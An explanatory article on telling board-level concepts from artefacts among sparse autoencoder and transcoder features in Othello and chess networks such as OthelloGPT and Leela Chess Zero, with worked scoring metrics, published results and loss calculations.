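# Telling board-level concepts from noise in sparse autoencoder features of board-game models

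## Board-game networks, sparse autoencoders and what it means for a feature to fire on a square

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a short list of active units. Researchers call each learned unit a feature, whether or not it means anything, but they hope each one will match something a person can recognise.

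Board games are convenient for testing the hope because a few lines of code can compute the true position after any sequence of moves, which lets us check a guess about a feature. Some guesses are easy to confirm, such as that a feature fires wherever the opponent has a knight. Other features fire in connection with scattered squares that suggest no obvious concept. The pattern may reflect a concept about the whole board, a by-product of training the autoencoder, or something the network uses that people have no word for. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of the games and networks, and some care about what it means for a feature to fire "on" a square.

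### Othello and the discs that never flip

Othello is played by Black and White on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with four discs on the central squares, and Black moves first. A legal move places a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken run of opposing discs lies between it and another disc of the mover's colour, along a row, column or diagonal. All discs in such runs then flip to the mover's colour. With Black on a4, White on b4 and c4, and d4 empty, Black can play d4 and turn b4 and c4 black. A player with no legal move passes. When neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

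Most discs can change colour many times in a game, but a stable disc can never flip again. To flip a disc, the opponent needs a disc on each side of it along some line. No line continues on both sides of a corner square, so a corner disc is stable from the moment a player places it. An edge disc can be flipped only along the edge, the one line that continues on both sides of it. If an unbroken run of discs of its own colour connects it to a corner, including the corner disc, then it is stable too, because the corner disc cannot flip, so its neighbour cannot, and so on along the run, and the opponent can never get a disc on that side.

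*How GPT learns layer by layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports features for stability in an Othello network. It labels an edge disc as stable if it is directly next to a stable disc, but the stated rule leaves out colour, so it can mislabel discs. If Black is on a1, White is on b1 and c1 is empty, the rule marks the white disc as stable, yet Black can flip it at once by playing c1. The paper's rule for interior discs, which requires eight stable neighbours, is sound as long as those neighbours really are stable, because any move that flipped the middle disc would also have to flip a neighbour.

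### Networks that read moves and networks that read squares

The Othello network in most of this work is OthelloGPT, from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). It is a small GPT, the kind of transformer that also underlies chatbots, trained on lists of Othello moves. At each move in the list it holds a vector of 512 numbers, its activations, which each of its eight layers updates. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, so the network had no strategy to imitate. It was trained only to predict the next move, with no reward for winning, and never received the board as input.

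On games outside the training set, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues then picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and retrained. The rate rose only to 0.02%, which memorised games cannot explain. Looking only at the top prediction slightly overstates the network's performance. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability OthelloGPT puts on all illegal moves and found that the total grows during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

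Li and colleagues tested whether the network keeps track of the board by using probes, which are classifiers trained with labels to read a property from a network's activations. Linear probes classified each square as black, white or empty, but their error rates never fell below 20%. Probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%. At first, this suggested that the network encoded the board non-linearly.

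Linear probes had done poorly because of how the squares were labelled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. Accuracy rose to 99.6%, against about 75% for "black", "white" and "empty". A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "theirs" on White's, so recovering its colour requires combining the "mine" or "theirs" label with whose turn it is, which no weighted sum of the two can do. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, points out that players sometimes pass, so relabelling every second move does not quite work, and each board has to be converted according to whose turn it actually is.

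Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses this board representation. They added the "mine", "theirs" or "empty" direction for one square to the activations and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. Measured against that board, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors without an edit to the activations and 0.10 after edits that flipped a disc. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, have since trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and conclude that these models also learn the layout of the board.

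Karvonen (2024) studied a close chess counterpart in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, training networks of 8 and 16 layers, again with 512 dimensions, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The networks read the game record as text ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"), one character at a time. Linear probes classified 99.1% of squares correctly in the smaller network and 99.6% in the larger, compared with roughly 75% in untrained copies. Subtracting the direction for a piece from the larger network's activations raised the share of its moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92%. Like OthelloGPT, these networks are move-sequence models, which read a game as a list and have no part of their design that corresponds to a square.

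Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, uses a very different network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It is a square-token model, which means it treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and its input is a position rather than a text history of moves. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), each square's input combines 112 numbers about the position with 64 more that encode which squares some piece could reach from there in one move, and all of these are projected to a 768-dimensional vector. Information passes between squares only after this projection, through attention, which works in both directions. The network scores a move using only the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

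*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that its square-token architecture added more than 100 rating points to Leela's playing strength. It describes the ability to attribute activations directly to squares as a further benefit.

### What the autoencoder computes

Write $x$ for the vector of 512 numbers that a move-sequence model holds at one token after some chosen layer. An SAE approximates it as a sum of a few fixed directions, in the notation of Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*:

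$$x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on this input. It is zero or positive, and the feature fires when it is above zero. The vector $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, which has length one and stays the same for every input. The term $b$ is a constant offset. If only features 7 and 31 fire, with activations 2.0 and 0.5, the reconstruction is $2.0\,d_7 + 0.5\,d_{31} + b$.

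An encoder computes the activations and a decoder turns them back into a vector:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f(x) + b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the columns of $W_d$ are the directions $d_i$. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small on average over many inputs:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activation, and the constant $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. The aim is to limit the number of features that fire at once, whose average is called $L_0$, but this count provides no useful gradient for training, so the second term uses the sum of activations instead. The decoder directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise halve every activation and double every direction, which would halve the activation penalty without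 changing the reconstruction.

Karvonen and colleagues trained such autoencoders on OthelloGPT and on the chess move-sequence model, with 4,096 or 8,192 features for 512-dimensional activations. With so many features, countless combinations could reproduce any given $x$, and the sparsity penalty determines which one the autoencoder uses. Neither term of the loss refers to the board, to human concepts or to what later layers do with $x$. A feature can lower the loss just by allowing common activation patterns to be reconstructed with a smaller sparsity penalty.

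The best worked-out example for Leela uses transcoders, which are related to SAEs. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders to predict a layer's output from its input through sparse features. These transcoders keep the $K$ largest activations and set the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. Like SAE features, transcoder features have activations and decoder directions.

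### Scoring a feature against the board

To test a guess about a feature, a researcher needs a board state property, which is a yes-or-no fact that code can compute from the position, such as "there is a knight on f3". The researcher then treats the feature as a crude classifier for that property. Karvonen and colleagues count the feature as "on" when its activation exceeds some fraction of its maximum in the data, and they try fractions from 0 to 0.9.

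Suppose a property holds in 200 of 1,000 positions. Feature A fires in 100 positions, and the property holds in 90 of them. Precision is the share of firings in which the property holds, here 90 out of 100, or 0.90. Recall is the share of the property's occurrences in which the feature fires, here 90 out of 200, or 0.45. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low whenever either is low.

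AUROC does not require a threshold. It is the probability that the feature activates more strongly on a random position with the property than on a random position without it, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Feature B in the table fires far more often. The AUROC values are calculated as if all firings of a feature were equally strong.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
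| Positions in which it fires | 100 | 400 |
| Of these, property holds | 90 | 190 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Recall | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.84 |

Feature B has a clearly better AUROC, although more than half of its firings are wrong. AUROC measures false alarms as a share of the 800 positions that lack the property, so 210 false alarms look tolerable. The effect is stronger for rarer properties. Showing that the property holds when the feature fires therefore requires high precision, and a high AUROC is not enough.

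A meaningful feature can have low recall because it represents something more specific than the concept being tested. Karvonen and colleagues, whose coverage and board reconstruction scores for whole autoencoders build on precision and recall, found many features for configurations such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Such a feature has excellent precision for "knight on f3" but poor recall, because it does not fire when the knight is there without the pawn.

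### Where a feature fires

In a square-token model each position produces 64 vectors, one for each square, and the same transcoder or SAE processes every one of them. A feature therefore has 64 activations in each position, and one can draw them on the board. Lin and colleagues write a firing as the feature's label followed by "@" and the square. One of their features, from Leela's first layer, fires exactly on the squares where the opponent has a knight, with precision and recall of 100%. In a familiar opening position, with White to move, its map looks like this:

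```
     position                  activation
     a b c d e f g h           a b c d e f g h
  8  r . b q k b . r        8  . . . . . . . .
  7  p p p p . p p p        7  . . . . . . . .
  6  . . n . . n . .        6  . . # . . # . .
  5  . . . . p . . .        5  . . . . . . . .
  4  . . B . P . . .        4  . . . . . . . .
  3  . . . . . N . .        3  . . . . . . . .
  2  P P P P . P P P        2  . . . . . . . .
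  1  R N B Q K . . R        1  . . . . . . . .
```

The feature fires at c6 and f6, meaning that the vectors for those two squares activate it and the other 62 do not. These locations do not necessarily show what the feature represents, because attention has been moving information between squares since the first layer. Lin and colleagues describe another feature, in the last layer, as firing on every square of positions that Leela scores as close to won; 89.9% of its firings fit that rule. The contents of a single square, such as g2, do not explain why this feature fires there.

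Jenner and colleagues found something similar when they replaced Leela's activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position, using hard puzzles that Leela solves. In the tenth layer, doing this on the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, cut the log odds of the right answer by 1.88 on average. Apart from the altered square and the landing square of the first move, the most influential other square reduced them by 0.55. So an activation on an empty square may relate to a piece that has not yet moved there.

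A move-sequence model offers no such map. OthelloGPT has one vector for each move, and that vector has to carry the entire board. A feature has a single activation there, and a record of its firings is a row of numbers. With invented values:

```
  move          21     22     23     24     25     26
  activation    0.0    0.0    3.2    0.0    2.7    0.0
```

This feature fires at moves 23 and 25, not at a square, and there is no particular reason to think the square where the player put a disc at move 23 is the one that matters. In the chess version, even a move is too coarse a unit, because "Nf3" is three tokens and the board has no definite state between them. Karvonen and colleagues took activations only from the token immediately before White's move.

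People nevertheless speak of such a feature's squares, and they get them by comparison. One collects the boards at the feature's strongest firings, works out how often each square holds, say, a disc of the player to move, and subtracts how often it does so in ordinary positions at the same stage of the game. Squares with a large difference are "its squares". Here is an invented result in percentage points, with dots for differences too small to matter:

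```
       a    b    c    d    e    f    g    h
  1    .    .    .    .    .    .    .    .
  2    .    .   +44   .    .    .    .    .
  3    .    .    .    .    .    .    .    .
  4    .    .    .    .    .    .    .   +31
  5    .    .    .    .    .    .    .    .
  6    .    .    .    .    .    .    .    .
  7    .    .    .    .    .   +38   .    .
  8    .    .    .    .    .    .    .    .
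```

The Othello map looks like the chess map above, but it averages over many boards instead of showing what happened in one position. Perhaps none of those boards had own discs on c2, f7 and h4 together. A feature that fires when any one of the three squares holds an own disc could produce much the same average as one that needs all three. Du and colleagues make their map differently, by scoring a feature against a property of each square in turn, but it also summarises many positions.

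The choice of comparison can also add squares to the map that have little to do with the feature. In chess, most pieces are on their starting squares early in the game, so a feature that only marks the opening will appear to track the pieces on dozens of squares. Karvonen and colleagues saw this effect with an SAE trained on the first layer of the chess model, which contains hardly any information about the board. The SAE's features recovered the position with an F1 score of 0.01 when the researchers excluded pieces still on their starting squares, and 0.52 when they included them.

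Perspective causes a subtler confusion. The same group found a chess feature that fires for a knight on e2 or e7, on opposite sides of the board. They suggest that it may respond to an opposing knight on the e-file, one step from the opponent's back rank, which is e2 when Black is to move and e7 when White is. The two would then be the same square when viewed from the perspective of the player to move.

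These checks don't explain every scattered feature. Suppose that c2, f7 and h4 still stand out after a fair comparison from a consistent perspective. The feature may represent a board-level concept, a property of several squares or of the whole position, such as how firmly a side holds the board, which shows most clearly on these three squares. It may instead be an artefact feature, which comes from the autoencoder's training or chance in the data and tracks nothing the network uses. Or it may be a compound feature, a combination of squares that the network does use but that no human player has ever had a reason to name.

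## The view that such features stand for concepts about the whole board

Players seldom explain a position square by square. A chess player might say that a king is poorly sheltered, or an Othello player that White will keep the right-hand edge, and the squares that justify the judgement may be far apart. A feature for such a judgement would have to look scattered on a map of the board. On this view, there is nothing wrong with a feature that seems to respond to c2, f7 and h4, because it tracks a relation between squares and the map shows only what stands on each one.

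### Stable discs in OthelloGPT

Du and colleagues looked for one such concept, the stable disc. Whether a disc is stable depends on more than one square, unless the disc is in a corner. They trained a copy of OthelloGPT and fitted SAEs to its activations after each of the eight layers. They then marked the stable discs in 104,000 positions from 2,000 games, using their somewhat faulty rule. For every pair of feature and square, they measured how well the feature's firings predicted whether the square held a stable disc, and they counted the pairs with an AUROC above 0.8.

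The number on each square of the resulting maps is a count of the features that passed the threshold there, not an average over boards. A similar tally for disc colour used SAEs trained from ten random seeds and took the 50 best features with an AUROC above 0.7 from each. Corners and edges stood out in layer 1, and central squares and edges stood out in layers 2 and 4. A high count on an edge square means that many features follow the colour of that square, but it is no evidence that any of them follows the edge as a whole.

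The middle layers have the most pairs for stability. For one seed, the twenty listed features total 8 pairs in layer 1, between 43 and 50 in each of layers 2 to 4, and at most 18 in any later layer. A second seed peaks in the same layers, but less sharply.

The individual features are more informative than the tally. Here are the AUROC values for one of them, from layer 2, with dots for squares that did not reach 0.8:

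```
       a    b    c    d    e    f    g    h
  1    .    .    .    .    .    .   .86  .95
  2    .    .    .    .    .    .    .   .91
  3    .    .    .    .    .    .    .   .89
  4    .    .    .    .    .    .    .   .88
  5    .    .    .    .    .    .    .   .86
  6    .    .    .    .    .    .    .   .85
  7    .    .    .    .    .    .    .    .
  8    .    .    .    .    .    .    .    .
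```

A feature for stability along the edges that meet at h1 could produce this map, but so could a much simpler feature that fires whenever there is a disc on h1. A run of stable discs along an edge has to start from a corner, so the simple feature would fire in most positions where the disc on h2 is stable. It would give more false positives for h5, because runs that long are rarer, so its score would fall with distance from the corner, as it does in this map. Du and colleagues acknowledge that what they interpret as stability may be a composition of simpler edge and corner configurations.

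A layer-4 feature that passed the threshold on 26 squares is a better candidate. Twelve of the squares appear in the paper's list of the best pairs: f1, a4 to a7, h6, h7, and c8 to g8. They lie on all four edges, none is a corner, and their scores all fall between 0.83 and 0.85. A feature for one corner would not score so evenly across all four edges. The second seed has a similar feature, with 20 squares in the same layer. These two features are the paper's best candidates for representing a property of the whole board, such as how much of the edge is settled. But stable discs accumulate as a game goes on, so a feature that fired late in the game would also score well on many edge squares. Only a comparison of positions from the same stage can rule that out.

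Du and colleagues connect stability with board control and long-term planning, and for human players the connection is sound. But OthelloGPT was trained on random legal moves, so holding an edge gives it no advantage. If it tracks stability, it seems more likely to do so because a disc that can never flip needs no further updating, which would make the rest of the board easier to track. Du and colleagues do not test whether the model uses stability this way. They run no interventions and propose perturbing the corner features as future work.

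The comparison with probes does not supply the missing evidence. Du and colleagues trained probes for disc colour, not for stability, and drew the probes' maps by counting neurons whose weights resemble the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.2). The SAE maps instead count features that classify a square well. This difference may explain why one map looks orderly and the other dispersed. On their project page, Du and colleagues call the work their first attempt at this kind of research, and it is best read as a source of candidates.

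The paper doesn't discuss features that involve odd combinations of squares. Its method would mostly miss them, because it counts only features that predict a property of a single square. A feature for a relation between c2, f7 and h4 could fire with perfect consistency and still fall below the threshold for each of the three squares.

### Features that make sense once they have a place

Chess networks that use a token for each square offer stronger support, because each feature fires on particular squares. Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder with 8,192 features on the fourth and fifth of the eight layers in Maia-3, a Chessformer model that predicts human moves. To interpret a feature, they collected the positions in which it fires most strongly and marked the squares where it fires. Many features fire on the squares involved in a fork or a pin. They report that others were hard to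 interpret from the positions alone but became clear once they marked the squares.

One of their features shows how this can happen. They describe it as firing on squares where the side to move can give check with a knight. With a white knight on d5 and Black's king on g8, those squares are e7 and f6, and both may be empty. In other positions the knight and king stand elsewhere, so the squares are different. Someone who compared the contents of each square across many such positions would find almost nothing in common. Marking the firing square makes the relation plain, because that square is always a knight's move from both the knight and the king.

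Several of the other descriptions have the same form: a square contested by pawns of both sides, an empty square beside a rook in the corner, an enemy king at risk of back-rank mate. Each depends on several squares, and some of the squares where the features fire are empty. These are the best published examples of features that would look like either noise or chess concepts, depending on how they are displayed.

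How common such features are is harder to judge. Monroe and colleagues annotated the first 20 features in each of two layers, which is close to a random sample because the order of features is arbitrary. Of the 38 features they captioned, they call six not interpretable and one not fully interpretable, which leaves about four in five with a description. But they chose these layers partly because early checks suggested that the features there were the easiest to interpret. Some descriptions are also loose. One feature fires on "either a rook in the corner or a center pawn movement option", so it stands for either two concepts or none. The annotations are based on each feature's strongest firings, and Monroe and colleagues don't report how many weaker firings fit the descriptions or how many features were obscure before the squares were marked. They call their interpretability results preliminary.

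### Written rules for Leela's features

Lin and colleagues went further by turning descriptions into rules and counting how often the firings fit them. They studied BT4, a version of Leela with 15 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, which is larger than the one Jenner and colleagues studied. Their transcoders have 16,384 features per layer, of which 30 fire on any one square.

They also decomposed attention. Each of their attention features works like a very small attention head. Its activation on square $i$ is a sum over all 64 squares:

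$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

The weight $A_{ij}$ is the attention from square $i$ to square $j$, and $v_j$ is a single number computed from the vector of square $j$. Each term of the sum is one square's contribution, so, unlike with any ordinary SAE feature, the terms show which squares caused the feature to fire on an unexpected square.

A selection from their results follows. "Own" means the side to move. Attention features carry an asterisk.

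| Rule for where the feature fires | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Every square, if Leela's value for the position is above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| Every square, if the value is below −0.8 | 83.1% | 77.7% |
| Squares of the same colour as the own king's square* | 100% | 8.6% |
| Enemy piece that an own pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Square where an enemy rook or queen threatens check within two moves* | 98.3% | 39.5% |
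| Square beside the enemy king where the own queen can give check* | 83.5% | 33.1% |
| Own rook or queen that a check will cost | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Square where the enemy queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Square where the own queen or rook can give check | 64.5% | 75.2% |

The two value features are the clearest board-level concepts reported in these networks. Their rules don't involve any piece or particular square. The "high value" feature's recall of 41.6% could mean that it covers the whole board in about two out of five winning positions. It could equally mean that it fires on about 27 of the 64 squares in every winning position. In the second case, its map would show scattered squares with nothing in common, even though the feature was tracking who is winning.

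Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to feature splitting, in which training divides one concept among several narrower features. Their feature for the starting square of Leela's preferred move is an extreme case, with a precision of 88.0% and a recall of 1.7%. With recall that low, it would take about 60 features with no overlap to cover every starting square. Confirming the explanation would require finding the other narrow features and showing that together they cover the concept, but the table has no such groups.

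Precision is the more serious problem. For the tactical transcoder features it is between 64.5% and 74%, so at least a quarter of the firings break the rule, even though Lin and colleagues ignored activations below 10% of a feature's maximum. They regard the scoring as conservative, since a fairly weak firing on the wrong square counts as a full error. A threat of mate in one is also rare enough that a precision of 67% must be far above chance, so something about the threat surely drives this feature. But it is unclear from these figures whether the feature stands for the threat or for a broader kind of danger that often includes one. The attention features in the same category have higher precision, at 83.5% and 98.3%.

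Lin and colleagues chose these examples to show the range of their findings, so the table can't be used to estimate how many features follow any rule. For a wider view, they asked three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, to score features from 1 to 5 without knowing each one's type. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 for consistency of firing, attention features 3.73, and the network's own neurons 2.05. The averages for complexity were 2.25, 2.54 and 1.45, respectively. The attention features might have scored higher if the players had seen which squares contributed to them.

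Players see far more order in these features than in single neurons. But the low complexity scores suggest that most of what they saw was simple, and a player's sense that a pattern is consistent does not establish what the pattern is. Some features still could not be interpreted. Lin and colleagues list several possible reasons, including "our limited ability to understand board-level characteristics", errors in the transcoders' reconstruction, and opacity in the network itself, but they do not choose between them.

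### From a feature to a move

A concept that Leela computes and never uses would be a weak sort of concept, so Lin and colleagues also measured what features do to the choice of move. They add a multiple of the feature's own contribution to the activations $h$ and let the network finish its computation:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\, a\, d$$

Here $a$ is the feature's activation, $d$ its decoder direction and $\alpha$ the steering factor. Setting $\alpha = -1$ removes the feature's contribution, and setting $\alpha = 1$ doubles it. The feature's effect on a move is the change in the probability Leela assigns to that move. The researchers use the same procedure to measure how one feature changes the activation of a later one, and they link the features with the largest effects into what they call a reasoning pathway. When they varied $\alpha$ from −2 to 2 for ten features in each of 100 positions,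 the change in probability was close to proportional to $\alpha$, with an average absolute correlation of 0.96.

Their main example is a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. Leela gives this move a probability of only 28.8% and slightly prefers a pawn capture on g7. Three attention features that fire on h7 take much of their activation from d3, where White has a bishop guarding h7. Someone looking only at h7 would not guess that these features concern a bishop. Cutting the connection from d3 in all three features lowered the probability of the mating move to 23.35%, and steering all three with $\alpha = -2$ lowered it to 0.7%.

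Another feature fires on the squares that an enemy rook defends along its rank. Here it fired on g7, where a black knight blocks the rook's path to h7. Copying its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, reduced the probability of the mate to 9.32%. This is good evidence that the feature is relational, because its rule relates a rook to a square and the network's choice of move changed in the direction the rule predicts.

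The white pawn on g2 is closer to the puzzle of odd squares. It plays no part in the mate, yet taking it off the board raised the probability of the mating move to 91.7%. Removing only the activation of an own-pawn feature on g2 raised it to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues trace this to the queen on h3, which the pawn protects. Without the pawn, features for a queen exchange weaken, and Leela becomes more likely to move the queen. This explanation accounts for little of the change, though it is plausible as chess. Steering the queen-exchange feature with $\alpha = -2$ raised the probability of the mate by only 3.62 percentage points, while removing the pawn feature's activation raised it by about 62 points. The rest of the effect must come through routes that nobody has identified, and an effect on the output is not enough by itself to identify a concept.

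### Concepts on squares that play no part in them

In all these chess examples, the square where the feature fires has some role in the concept, even if it is an empty landing square. A harder case is a feature that fires on a square with no role. The design of the networks gives a reason to expect such features, because Leela has no separate place for conclusions about the whole position. If it computes that White is winning, that result has to be stored in vectors that also describe squares.

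Every square receives information about the whole board. Some of it is in the input. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), the input for each square includes castling rights, repetitions and the number of positions since the last capture, pawn move or castling. A feature that fires all over the board may copy one of these inputs. Attention then spreads more information between squares. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes a module in Leela, Smolgen, that compresses all the squares into one vector and uses it to adjust how much each square attends to every other. In Maia-3, Monroe and colleagues separated the part of attention that depends on the squares' contents from the part that depends on geometry. The content part directed different squares to largely the same places, with an average correlation of 0.816 between squares of one position.

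Image networks provide a precedent. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and keeps one vector for each, much as Leela keeps one for each square. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a large model called DINOv2, about 2% of these vectors were roughly ten times as long as the rest. The long vectors appeared on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background.

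The researchers then trained linear classifiers on the long vectors and on ordinary ones. The long vectors contained much less local information. Classifiers predicted a patch's position in the picture with 41.7% accuracy from an ordinary vector and 22.8% from a long one, and reconstructions of the patch's pixels were also worse from long vectors. But a single long vector contained more information about the whole picture. Classifiers identified the type of aircraft with 79.1% accuracy from a long vector and 17.1% from an ordinary one, and the model of car with 85.2% and 10.8%. On ImageNet, a broad collection of everyday images, the gap was much smaller, 69.0% against 65.8%.

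Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses the vectors of patches that contain little information to store information about the whole image. To test this, they trained models with a few extra vectors, called registers, that belong to no patch, and the long patch vectors disappeared. Someone who tried to interpret a long patch vector by looking at its patch would see a piece of sky and not know that the vector encoded an aeroplane.

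*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) finds that a small set of neurons creates the long vectors. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) applies SAEs to such vectors in CLIP, a model of images and text, to find the features that hold the global information. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, did the same in DINOv2 but found mostly texture and background. Removing the five most active features from the long vectors changed the model's representation by only 0.31%.

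These findings don't necessarily contradict each other, because Varma and colleagues used the small version of DINOv2, and Darcet and colleagues had found long vectors only in the three largest versions. One can select the longest 2.37% of vectors in a small model whether or not it reuses patches. The result is a reason not to assume that every unusual vector holds global information, but it provides little evidence about the large models.

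Nobody appears to have shown this kind of reuse in a chess network. The "high value" feature comes closest, but by Lin and colleagues' rule it belongs on every square, not just a few that the network has set aside. A chessboard also has less spare room than a photograph. Leela scores a move from the final vectors of its starting and landing squares, so the vector of any square that a piece can reach is needed for local information. Lin and colleagues found that the features with the most influence on a move are concentrated on those two squares in the later layers, and by the last layer almost all of that influence is there. A concept stored on an uninvolved square would have to affect the move in an earlier layer, or else affect the estimate of who is winning. The latter is possible in Chessformer models, which predict the result from the average of all 64 final vectors and so give every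 square equal weight.

The experiment would be simple to carry over to board-game models. Researchers could compare the vectors of empty squares that no piece can soon reach with those of busy squares, and test whether the empty squares' vectors contain less information about their surroundings and more about the whole position.

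## The view that such features are artefacts of training the autoencoder

An odd feature might not track anything. If the feature for c2, f7 and h4 exists only because it lowered the autoencoder's loss, it doesn't represent a concept.

### How a meaningless feature lowers the loss

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual form of the loss, with the reconstruction error squared:

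$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

Suppose that in a certain kind of position the reconstruction always misses by the same vector, with length $r$ and direction $d$. The squared error there is $r^2$. Now add a feature with decoder direction $d$ that fires in those positions with activation $a$. The error shrinks to $r - a$ and the penalty grows by $\lambda a$, so the loss changes from $r^2$ to

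$$(r - a)^2 + \lambda a$$

The slope of this expression, $-2(r - a) + \lambda$, is zero at $a = r - \lambda/2$. The loss is then $\lambda r - \lambda^2/4$, and the gain from having the feature is

$$r^2 - \lambda r + \frac{\lambda^2}{4} = \left(r - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

The feature therefore lowers the loss whenever $r$ is greater than $\lambda/2$. With $r = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, its best activation is 0.9 and the loss falls from 1 to 0.19. The gain depends on the length of the missing vector but not on its direction, so it would be the same whether $d$ represented a pinned knight or a quirk of the sixth layer's arithmetic.

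Karvonen and colleagues' loss doesn't square the error, which changes the threshold but not the conclusion. If the remaining error has length $e$ and is at right angles to $d$, using the feature lowers the loss whenever $r$ exceeds $\lambda e/\sqrt{1 - \lambda^2}$, for $\lambda$ below 1. The Leela transcoders have no activation penalty, only a limit of 30 features per square. Up to that limit, using another feature adds no penalty, so on a square with little to describe, some of the 30 may only correct small errors.

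An autoencoder has a fixed number of features, so whether a leftover error gets one depends on the gain from correcting it multiplied by how often it occurs. With $\lambda = 0.2$, an error of size 1 in one position out of 1,000 gives an average gain of 0.00081, slightly less than the 0.001 from an error of size 0.2 in one position out of ten. The encoder must also pick out the right positions from a weighted sum of the activations, because firing elsewhere adds both error and penalty. An artefact feature therefore depends on some regularity, but the network need not use that regularity.

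In board games, the most likely sources of such features are situations that are uncommon in the training data but closely resemble each other. Chess games that begin with the same rare opening share an arrangement of pieces for many moves. A feature that corrected the autoencoder's reconstruction for those games would have a map of the squares that arrangement occupies. The last few moves of Othello games are another candidate, since OthelloGPT predicts them poorly and its activations may contain regular errors there. So are moves to squares that players seldom use at that stage of the game, such as a corner taken very early. This is a hypothesis, and there seems to be no published test of it. A first check would be whether an odd feature fires mostly in games with the same opening or at the same move number.

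### Bundles of squares

The penalty also favours combining unrelated squares into one feature. Suppose that own discs on c2, f7 and h4 each add a vector of length $s$ to the activations, and that the three vectors are at right angles to each other. When all three discs are present, three separate features need a total activation of $3s$. A single feature in the combined direction gives the same reconstruction with an activation of $\sqrt{3}\,s$, or about $1.73s$, which lowers the penalty by about $1.27\lambda s$. The network may still handle the three squares separately, as the single-square edits by Nanda and colleagues suggest, in which case the combination would exist only in the autoencoder.

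Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give an everyday example of the same temptation to bundle things that appear together. Someone with a tiny vocabulary who sees a tree by a sidewalk every morning might coin the word "sidewalktree". They use the example to argue against bundles, because the word doesn't help describe a tree that stands alone, and separate words are more useful once trees and sidewalks appear apart.

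Their argument assumes that a few features are enough to describe each situation. An Othello board after 50 moves holds 54 discs. An autoencoder that averages 20 active features can't use a separate one for each disc, so some features have to cover several squares, and the loss doesn't require those squares to be neighbours or to form a concept. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, make the related point that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, is not necessarily rare. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, cite a theoretical analysis in which Cui and colleagues find that SAEs don't fully recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. Board squares are about as far from meeting that condition as any data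 researchers have used.

### Good scores without the right features

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder that reconstructs its data well has found the right features. They used artificial data whose true features they knew. Each data point was the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They trained autoencoders with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, so a perfect solution was available.

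When all directions were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance in the data, but one of them, BatchTopK, had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The data contained only those directions, so almost all of BatchTopK's features must have been mixtures or accidents. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every input, recovered 99.9% of the directions. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

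At least for common features, the TopK result is mildly reassuring about the Leela transcoders, which limit features in the same way. But Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders, and TopK's advantage disappeared in their tests on a real language model.

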